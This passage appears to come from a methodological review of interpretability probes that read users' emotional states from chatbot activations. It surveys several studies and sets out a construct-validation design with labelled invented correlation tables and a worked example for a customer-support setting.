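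Some exaggeration is expected, because errors in the students' answers weaken the correlations between their scores. After Spearman's correction for these errors, whether the models still exaggerate depends on how finely the questionnaires are divided. The slopes for the larger models stay between 1.19 and 1.39 with the seven whole questionnaires, but fall to between 0.62 and 0.92 with all 16 scales, where the exaggeration disappears. Hsu and colleagues trust the higher figures, because several of the 16 scales have only two questions and an estimated reliability as low as 0.30. Dividing by such low values probably corrects too much. When they kept only the five most reliable scales, the slopes were again above 1.2, but five scales provide just ten correlations.

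Hsu and colleagues found a direction in each model's activations for each scale. For loneliness, for example, they gave the model invented questionnaire profiles in which every loneliness answer was at its maximum or minimum and all other answers were random, then took the difference between the average activations for the two groups. They compared the similarity between each pair of directions with the correlation between the same two scales in the students' answers. The agreement was 0.66 in Qwen 14B Instruct and 0.37 to 0.42 in two other large models trained to follow instructions. It never exceeded 0.14 in the seven models without that training.

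Any related wording in the questions, such as those about loneliness and life satisfaction, doesn't explain the agreement, because controlling for how similar the questions were in meaning lowered it by less than 0.03 in every model. The directions in Qwen 14B Instruct, with a slope of 0.77, didn't exaggerate the students' correlations, but the model's answers and the scores that probes decoded from its activations did.

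Those probes had slopes of 1.38 to 1.77, but part of the excess over 1 comes from the probes. Suppose the activations contained only one usable signal, such as how gloomy a student's answers were. Probes for loneliness, distress and life satisfaction would all pick up that signal, and their outputs would correlate perfectly, positively or negatively, whatever the real correlations were. Hsu and colleagues ran their procedure on artificial data with known correlations and got slopes of up to 1.56, where a perfect procedure would give 1. Probes for stress, sadness and anxiety could also be more strongly correlated than the states are, so a strong correlation between two of them is weak evidence about how those states are related in users.

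The probes predicted individual students' scores only moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.29 in Llama 8B Instruct on scales whose answers the model had not seen. Shuffling the activations among students removed most of the structure in the predictions, which rules out chance. But a plain regression from the answers in the prompt to the missing scores might do as well, and would be the natural baseline.

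In an abstract presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Hsu and colleagues suggested that differences in the models' output mainly reflect how the models read out their internal representations. The November text states more cautiously that the results identify no causal path from the directions to the answers. Its result for Qwen 14B without instruction training supports this caution, because the model's answers exaggerated the correlations, with a slope of 1.28, even though its directions barely matched the students' correlations.

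Comparing patterns in this way is useful for studying user states because the researcher needs only a survey of how stress, sadness and anxiety correlate in a similar population, not knowledge of how any particular user feels. For the same reason, the comparison can't validate readings of individuals. A model could represent the relationships among the three states correctly and still represent every anxious user as calm. The prompt also told the model to answer as the student, so the activations may describe a role the model is playing rather than a person it is talking to.

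### Emotion labels from another language model

Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, used about 400,000 short messages in seven categories (anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and neutral). All the labels came from a language model, Qwen3-32B, rather than from people. The model first sorted Reddit comments into the categories. Because many comments were neutral, it also rewrote some of them to express a given emotion and wrote new posts, then classified the results.

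By the paper's counts, fewer than half of the emotional messages given to the probes were in a person's original wording. For fear, 6,794 messages were original comments, and Qwen rewrote or composed the other roughly 23,000. Much of this test is therefore circular in the same way as tests on role-played users.

Zhang and Zhong trained small neural networks as probes to predict emotion from the last token of each message in several Qwen3 and Llama models. On a test set with equal numbers of messages in each emotion category, where guessing gives 14%, the probe on Qwen3-8B's final layer was 80.6% accurate. Asking the same model to name the emotion gave 78.7%. The gap was much wider in the smallest model, where the probe scored 71.7% and asking scored 51.0%, so a weak model's activations can contain information about emotion that doesn't appear in its answers. The model that labelled the messages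 belongs to the same family as the probed Qwen models, which may have raised their agreement a little.

For a baseline, they trained a probe on layer 0, the vectors that enter the network before any processing. It scored 14.3%, which is chance. The probe received only the last token's vector, which at that stage contains nothing from the rest of the message, so this score doesn't show whether the emotion can be predicted from the words alone. A fair baseline would be a word classifier that receives the whole message.

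Zhang and Zhong also report that the emotional tone of an opening message stays detectable for hundreds of tokens. If so, a probe's output on a user's tenth message may partly reflect the tone of the first, which would make it differ from a psycholinguistic score of the tenth message alone.

### Moving a probe's reading without moving the answer

Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, took their labels from a standard Big Five questionnaire, in which each of the 60 statements belongs to one of the five traits. They asked several chat models to name the trait for each statement and trained linear probes to predict the trait from the activations at the last token. The probes became accurate within the first fifth of the layers and stayed accurate through the last layer. This shows that the models can sort statements by trait, but it involves no measurement of people because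 nobody filled in the questionnaire.

In the more useful part of the study, Harada and Hamada tried to control Llama 3 8B by changing its neurons' activations. They looked for neurons that were more active for one trait's statements than for the rest. They then raised the activations of the neurons for a target trait, such as extraversion, to nearly their highest normal value and lowered those for the correct trait to nearly their lowest.

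| Neurons changed | What the researchers checked | Success in producing the target trait |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of one middle layer | The probe's reading | Above 80% for some traits |
| 30% of the whole model | The trait the model names | Up to about 50% |
| One middle layer only | The trait the model names | Close to 0% |

The first and last rows show that a change within one layer can reverse a probe's reading while barely changing the model's answer. With the larger change, the model often named extraversion when the target was a different trait, so even the successes were not very specific.

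The test was also easy for the probe, because Harada and Hamada used the same 60 statements to choose the neurons, set their values and measure the effect, and they counted only statements the probe had already classified correctly. The gap still matters for steering experiments on user states, where a change in the anxiety probe's reading shows only that the edit altered the activations the probe reads.

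### Text scores as predictors of a chatbot's advice

The June 2026 study *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* combined real conversations, LIWC-22 and probes to examine why chatbots give different users different advice. Neplenbroek and colleagues took 8,011 conversations from PRISM and 26,521 from the Community Alignment Dataset, and added a question to the end of each one, such as what salary to request or whether to see a doctor. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B answered 50 questions on each of five subjects.

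The researchers then described every conversation with many features, including LIWC-22 scores, the output of emotion and politeness classifiers, concreteness ratings, a readability score, the topic and the user's self-reported demographics. They used all of these features in a regression to predict the average advice. The regression penalised large coefficients, so the coefficients of features that contributed little shrank towards zero.

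Topic was generally the best predictor. On the Community Alignment conversations, the regression explained 77.5% of the variance in Llama's salary recommendations. Conversations about luxury travel were associated with higher recommended salaries, and those about budgets or job hunting with lower ones. LIWC scores were also predictive, though some of them also count topic-specific words.

The topic feature had an advantage over LIWC in that dataset. Most participants began with one of 560 ready-made opening messages, and the researchers treated each one as a topic, so the topic feature identified the exact wording of the first message, which LIWC could only summarise. A simpler comparison on PRISM, which has just 22 broad topics, gives a better sense of scale. Gemma's salary recommendations for two users differed on average by the following amounts.

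| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same demographic group | $1,494 | $1,678 |
| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

Users who share both a topic and a group still differ by nearly $1,500, which is the largest part of the difference. A change of topic adds about $180, and a change of group adds at most $14.

These regressions test what predicts the model's behaviour. They don't test a probe, because they don't include any probe's output. They also can't show that the model infers anything about the user. A chatbot may suggest a lower salary after a conversation about budgets because it has inferred that the user is poor, or only because the conversation mentioned small sums of money.

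The study did train linear probes on Llama and Gemma, but to predict demographics that users had reported. When choosing between two equally common groups, the best probes reached a macro-F1 of about 0.7, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This result from real conversations is well below the dashboard probes' accuracy of more than 90% on role-played users. Older work on authors also shows that a probe's performance on one kind of text is a poor guide to its performance on another. *SocioProbe* (Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) found that a probe on RoBERTa could identify gender from public figures' Facebook posts with an F1 of 0.81, but only 0.57 from the posts of members of Congress.

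### The comparison that nobody seems to have published

Searches of preprints up to December 2026 found no study that scores real users' messages with a psycholinguistic tool and tests a chat model's user-state probes against those scores. Such a study may exist in a journal or inside a company. The published studies use other designs, which support different conclusions.

| Study | What it compares | What a good result can support |
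|---|---|---|
| Soni and colleagues | Activations and writers' own ratings | The activations contain information about how the writer feels |
| Maharjan and colleagues | Embeddings and authors' personality scores | The embeddings contain information about authors, possibly including who they are |
| Hsu and colleagues | Directions in a model and correlations between people's scores | The model relates psychological concepts as people's answers do |
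| Zhang and Zhong | Activations and another model's emotion labels | Two models classify emotional text alike |
| Harada and Hamada | Edits to neurons, probe readings and the model's answers | An edit changes what the model says as well as what the probe reads |
| *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* | Text scores, demographics and the model's advice | Some features of a conversation predict the advice better than others |

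Only the first of these studies compares activations with what people said they felt at the time, and none tests whether a chatbot believes its user is in a particular state. Choi and colleagues did measure a chatbot's beliefs about real users, but those beliefs were about gender.

Two other papers come close to such a comparison. *Where meaning lives* (2026) uses psycholinguistic ratings as probe targets and compares how well each layer predicts them, but the ratings describe single words rather than the people who write them. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) uses emotion probes on a small Llama model to score each message that AI agents sent one another. The probes are used in place of LIWC, so the experiment assumes they are valid and doesn't test them.

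The obstacle is probably the available data rather than the work involved. Neplenbroek and colleagues already had LIWC-22 scores for the user's side of each PRISM conversation, and extracting the activations took about ten minutes per model. In an afternoon, a researcher could train a stress probe on other data, run it on those activations and correlate its output with the LIWC scores. That would give r₁, the correlation between probe and text score, but not r₂, because PRISM's survey covered people's backgrounds and not their mood while typing. The service workers' essays have the opposite gap. They come with thousands of reports of how the writer felt, so anyone with access could compute r₂, but the workers weren't talking to a chatbot, and privacy rules keep the essays from being released.

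## A validation design that combines several measures

Testing a user-state probe properly would require chatbot conversations and mood reports from the same people at the same time. For example, a researcher might want to know whether a probe on the model behind a shop's customer-support chat detects stress in customers who write about late parcels, refunds and locked accounts. Self-reports are the best single label for stress, but they contain errors, so the study needs several measures whose errors differ.

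### Validating a measure without a perfect criterion

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, recommended construct validation when no single criterion is fully adequate. The researcher works out what should be true of a measure if it captures the construct, then tests as many of those predictions as possible. Their example is a test intended to measure proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam, which could also happen if the test measured academic ambition. Anxiety is the better explanation because the scores also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the students are and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with the students' social class or career aims.

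Cronbach and Meehl call the web of expected relationships around a construct its nomological network. For stress in a support chat, the researcher might predict that readings will be higher when a customer needs a parcel tonight or is writing about the same fault for the third time, and that customers with high readings will abandon more chats. If a prediction fails, the problem could be the probe, the measure it was compared with, or the researcher's idea of stress, and the failure alone doesn't show which.

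People can also come to trust a measure more than the one they first used to check it. Early thermometers had to agree roughly with how hot things felt, but people now trust a thermometer over their hands because its readings fit other facts, such as melting points, more consistently. Similarly, people could come to trust a stress probe over self-reports if the probe better predicted abandoned chats and repeat complaints.

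Jacobs and Wallach, who brought these ideas into machine learning, distinguish seven aspects of construct validity. Besides convergent and discriminant validity, a researcher should ask whether the readings look plausible, cover the whole construct, predict related facts, support reasonable hypotheses, and have acceptable consequences when people use them. They warn that agreement with a poorly validated measure can give "a false sense of security". For example, COMPAS, a program used in the US justice system to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, treats arrests as a stand-in for crimes. Its scores would probably agree with those of other programs that do the same, which would hide their shared mistake. Similarly, a probe and a dictionary score could agree because both respond to frightened words.

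Many researchers still rely on one kind of evidence. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) examined 50 tasks in which social scientists used language models as measuring instruments. The researchers reported some validation for 42 of the tasks, but tested only one aspect of validity in 28 of them. In eight tasks, they took the correct answers from an off-the-shelf tool such as LIWC, and in six of those they hadn't checked the tool on their own task.

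### Stress and sadness in one table

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, introduced a table that makes shared errors easier to see. They treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method, because its scores depend on both. In one older study they re-examined, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74. The courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The correlations depended far more on the method than on the trait.

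Finding this out takes at least two traits and two methods. The researcher can measure stress and sadness, each by self-report, dictionary score, probe, and ratings from people who see only the message. The invented correlations below show what a good pair of probes might produce. Correlations between two measures of the same trait are in bold.

| | Stress, report | Sadness, report | Stress, dictionary | Sadness, dictionary | Stress, raters | Sadness, raters | Stress, probe |
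|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness, report | 0.42 | | | | | | |
| Stress, dictionary | **0.22** | 0.09 | | | | | |
| Sadness, dictionary | 0.09 | **0.22** | 0.20 | | | | |
| Stress, raters | **0.50** | 0.20 | **0.19** | 0.11 | | | |
| Sadness, raters | 0.20 | **0.50** | 0.11 | **0.19** | 0.30 | | |
| Stress, probe | **0.45** | 0.18 | **0.18** | 0.11 | **0.32** | 0.15 | |
| Sadness, probe | 0.18 | **0.45** | 0.11 | **0.18** | 0.15 | **0.32** | 0.25 |

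Campbell and Fiske set four requirements. First, the bold correlations should be clearly above zero. Second, each should exceed the correlations between different states measured by different methods. For example, the stress probe's correlation with reported stress (0.45) exceeds its correlation with reported sadness (0.18). Third, each should exceed the correlations between different states measured by the same method, which are 0.25 for the two probes and 0.42 for the two reports. Fourth, the states should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods measure them, and checking this would require a third state, such as anger. The correlations between stress and sadness needn't be zero, since stressed people are often sad as well.

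The dictionary does badly even in this favourable example. The stress list correlates with the stress probe at 0.18, lower than both the correlation between the two probes and that between the two word lists. The low figure is mostly due to the dictionary, but a researcher who had only the dictionary couldn't tell whether the problem was in the dictionary or the probe.

Now suppose that both probes detect general negativity instead. Their correlations with the other measures might look like this.

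| Measure compared with the stress probe | Probe that detects stress | Probe that detects general negativity |
|---|---|---|
| Reported stress | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Reported sadness | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Raters, stress | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Raters, sadness | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Dictionary, stress | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Dictionary, sadness | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Sadness probe | 0.25 | 0.85 |

The equal correlation with sadness and the 0.85 correlation between the two probes show that the stress probe isn't specific to stress, which its 0.38 correlation with reported stress wouldn't reveal alone. Controlling for reported sadness isn't enough to detect this problem, because the general probe would still correlate with reported stress at 0.26. The dictionary scores would barely distinguish the two probes either. With 600 customers, the difference between 0.18 and 0.11 has a standard error of about 0.05, so chance could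 easily produce or hide it.

A likely failure is that the measures pick up general negativity rather than anything more specific. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026) had language models rate one-minute spoken diaries by 108 people for five kinds of psychological problem. The ratings' average correlation with matching self-reports was 0.28 for daily changes within a person and 0.42 for differences between people. The strongest correlations, 0.43 and 0.61, were for negative affectivity, a general tendency towards distress. Ringwald and colleagues had suspected that general distress would be an "easy target" in natural language. Their averages also suggest that the invented 0.45 is optimistic for one chat message.

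Passing the first of Campbell and Fiske's requirements is therefore weak evidence. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied the first three requirements to personality measures of simulated users. Of 360 tests, 99% passed the first but only 68% passed all three. Measures that come from the probed model itself can also lack specificity. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) found that models' numerical ratings of their own states were most strongly associated with the matching probe in only 9 of 32 cases.

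Campbell and Fiske define validity as agreement between methods that are as different as possible, so a language-model rater shouldn't replace human raters, although it could be a useful fifth method. Human ratings also add information to self-reports. *Researcher-Rated "Snapshots" of Stress*, a study from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, compared people's ratings of their own stress with researchers' ratings of the circumstances those people described in writing. Each set of ratings explained some differences in depression and anxiety symptoms that the other didn't.

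### Collecting the data

The researcher first writes down the claim the study will test. Here the shop wants to pass stressed customers to its staff, so the probe's output P has to match the customer's real state U. The later steps also give some evidence about the model's belief B.

Garg recommends choosing the target, the full input and the simple features before looking at any probe scores. Here the target is self-reported stress, and the full input is the whole conversation up to that self-report. The simple features are the topic, message length, LIWC scores and word counts.

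Next, the researcher invites a random sample of customers to take part. After a consenting customer sends a message, and before the reply appears, they answer two questions about how stressed and how sad they feel at that moment. *Randomized Personalized Trial for Stress Management Compared to Standard of Care* used a single question of this kind, sent by text message, with answers from 0 ("Not at all") to 10 ("Very much"). Asking before the customer writes might lead them to mention their stress, and asking after the reply would partly measure how they felt about the reply. The answers must stay out of the chatbot's context, or the probe could simply detect the number. The researcher should also record who declines.

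Before fitting the final probe, the researcher decides whose state it should predict and where it should read the activations. It should predict the customer's state, not the chatbot's tone or the feelings of someone the customer mentions. A sensible position is the last token of the customer's message, before any added question. Martorell and Bianchi found that asking a model to rate its own state moved the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with its reading after the next ordinary user message. Asking about the length of the model's last response moved it just as far. Their probes measured the model's states, not the user's, but the result is a good reason to keep extra questions out of the conversation.

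The researcher should choose the layer using only the training data, because picking the layer that does best on the test data would inflate the result. If 30 readings were unrelated to each other and to stress, the best of them would still correlate with stress at about 0.08 by chance across 600 test customers. The inflation from picking the best layer would usually be smaller, since neighbouring layers contain similar information, but it is easy to avoid.

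Suppose 2,000 customers take part. The researcher fits the probe and the baselines on 1,400 who wrote about parcels and refunds, and tests them on the other 600, who wrote about locked accounts. A probe that had learned to recognise particular people, or that missing parcels are stressful, would do badly on this test. A second test on new customers with the old topics would show how much of any drop in performance comes from the change of topic. If some customers also rated later chats, the researcher could check whether the probe follows changes in a person's stress or only separates generally stressed people from calm ones.

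### Testing the probe

The researcher first predicts stress from the simple features alone to set a baseline, then trains a strong text model on the same reports to estimate the highest accuracy achievable from the text. Finally, the researcher predicts stress from the simple features and the probe's output together. The improvement over the baseline shows how much the probe adds.

*Evaluating Large Language Model–Derived Outputs as Psychological Measures* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison without a probe. For 15 days, 279 Korean call-centre workers recorded spoken accounts of their mood and stress and rated their stress from 0 to 10. GPT-5.2 scored the transcripts on 13 features such as anxiety and time pressure, and LIWC scored English translations of them on matching categories. The researchers then predicted the daily stress of workers who weren't in the training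 data.

| Information used | Variance in daily stress explained |
|---|---|
| Background information and word count | 13.2% |
| The same, with LIWC scores | 16.9% |
| The same, with GPT-5.2 scores | 30.4% |
| The same, with both sets of scores | 31.3% |

LIWC explained little beyond the background information and almost nothing beyond GPT-5.2's scores, although the translation may have put it at a disadvantage. The two anxiety scores correlated at only 0.08, so a stress probe that matched one might easily have disagreed with the other. Some recording prompts asked directly about stress, so ordinary support chats would probably give lower figures. Jeong and colleagues didn't test discriminant validity, so the sadness measures are an important addition here.

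The next step is to edit messages so that the user's implied state varies independently of the emotion words. Suppose a customer writes, "My parcel hasn't arrived. Can you check where it is?" Adding "It's a present, and the party starts in an hour" should raise the stress reading more than the sadness reading. Adding "It was the last thing my father ordered before he died" should raise the sadness reading more. Neither addition names a feeling. Adding "My neighbour is stressed about her parcel too" introduces a stress word but shouldn't raise the customer's stress reading much. Human raters should confirm that the edits change the implied state as intended.

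Cronbach and Meehl also recommend checking whether a measure detects changes an experimenter has produced. The edits do this only in part, because they change the text but not anyone's actual stress. They can show what kind of information the probe responds to, but they can't replace the self-reports.

Finally, the researcher steers the model along the stress direction without changing the messages, and compares the replies. A judge sees two replies in random order and picks the one that treats the customer as more stressed. Martorell and Bianchi used a language model as the judge in a similar test of their probes. The judge picked the reply steered towards the named state between 63% and 97% of the time, depending on the model and the state, compared with 50% for guessing.

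For the customer-support study, the researcher should also steer along the sadness direction and along random directions of the same length. If steering towards stress makes the chatbot offer condolences, the direction probably isn't specific to stress. To help show whether the model's revealed belief has changed, the researcher could then ask it to write a note handing the customer over to a colleague, and check whether the note describes the customer as stressed.

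### A worked result

Suppose that the simple features explain 12% of the variance in reported stress among the 600 test customers. Adding the probe raises this to 25%, and the best predictor that uses the full text explains 40%. Garg's score for what a probe adds to the simple features is

(R² of words and probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor) = (0.25 − 0.12) / (0.40 − 0.12) = 0.13 / 0.28 = 0.46.

The probe recovers 46% of the headroom. With 600 customers, the gain of 0.13 has a standard error of about 0.024, so even if the floor and ceiling were known exactly, the share could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 63%.

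The floor and ceiling are also estimates. A text model trained on only 1,400 reports probably predicts less well than the text allows, and if the true ceiling were 0.50, the share would fall to 34%. If a richer set of simple features explained 18% and the combined prediction stayed at 25%, the share would be 0.07/0.22, or 32%. Random error in the self-reports shrinks all three R² values by the same factor, which cancels out of the share. With a reliability of 0.8, for example, the corrected values would be 0.15, 0.31 and 0.50, and the share would still be 46%.

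This would be good evidence that the activations contain information about customers' stress that the simple features miss, and that this information generalizes to new people and a new topic. The correlations with sadness would show whether the information is specific to stress. If the stress probe correlated equally with the stress and sadness reports, the 46% would measure how well it detects general negativity.

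The result does not show what the model believes about the customer, because a probe fitted to self-reports can use clues that the chatbot ignores. If the probe's reading rose and fell with the level of stress implied by edited messages, it would be more plausible that the model represents stress. If steering along the probe's direction made the replies and handover notes treat the customer as stressed, that would be evidence that the direction affects the chatbot's behaviour. A lack of effect would be only weak evidence against this, because the steering method might be at fault.

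For the shop's purpose, the best text predictor may be the better choice, since it explains 40% of the variance and the probe with the simple features explains only 25%. But the probe adds almost no computation per message because the chatbot has already computed the activations, whereas a large text predictor has to process the message again.

### What cheap scores can do

Dictionary scores still belong in the baseline, and they give the table a method that doesn't depend on any language model.

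Dictionary scores can also help the researcher choose cases. If few customers are very stressed, a random sample may contain too few of them, so the researcher could invite a larger share of customers with high scores and correct for the unequal chances of selection afterwards. Inviting only high scorers would miss the stressed customers who write plainly. Human raters could also start with the messages on which the score and the probe disagree.

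Dictionary scores can help detect drift after the study. If the average probe reading jumps in the week the shop updates its chatbot but the average dictionary score stays the same, the update has probably changed the activations, and the researcher should refit the probe. If both averages rise, customers may have started to write differently, perhaps because of a delivery strike.

The self-reports are the expensive part, since scoring the messages with a dictionary would cost almost nothing. Jeong and colleagues paid each participant 100,000 won, about $75, for completing the study. For the 279 people in the analysis, that comes to roughly $6 per usable day. At $6 per report, 2,000 reports would cost $12,000, not counting staff time or the human raters. Dropout adds to the cost. The study enrolled 486 people and excluded 207, mostly because they missed the follow-up questionnaire.

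Still, $12,000 is a small price for a system that may read millions of conversations, and two questions per customer are a light burden compared with the 81 items a day that Ringwald and colleagues' participants answered. Researchers can keep the burden low by asking a limited sample about the states that matter most and using text scores for the rest, as long as nobody treats those scores as the correct answers.

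Automatic scoring isn't clearly better for privacy than self-reports. Self-reports create a sensitive record, and a customer who needs a refund may not feel free to refuse. Jeong and colleagues raise the same concern about workers whose employer sponsors a study. They say employers shouldn't see individual results, and participants should be able to view and withdraw their data. A shop should follow similar rules and make clear that refusing won't affect the customer's case. But a shop can run a dictionary or a probe on every message without asking, and customers may never learn that it has scored their stress.
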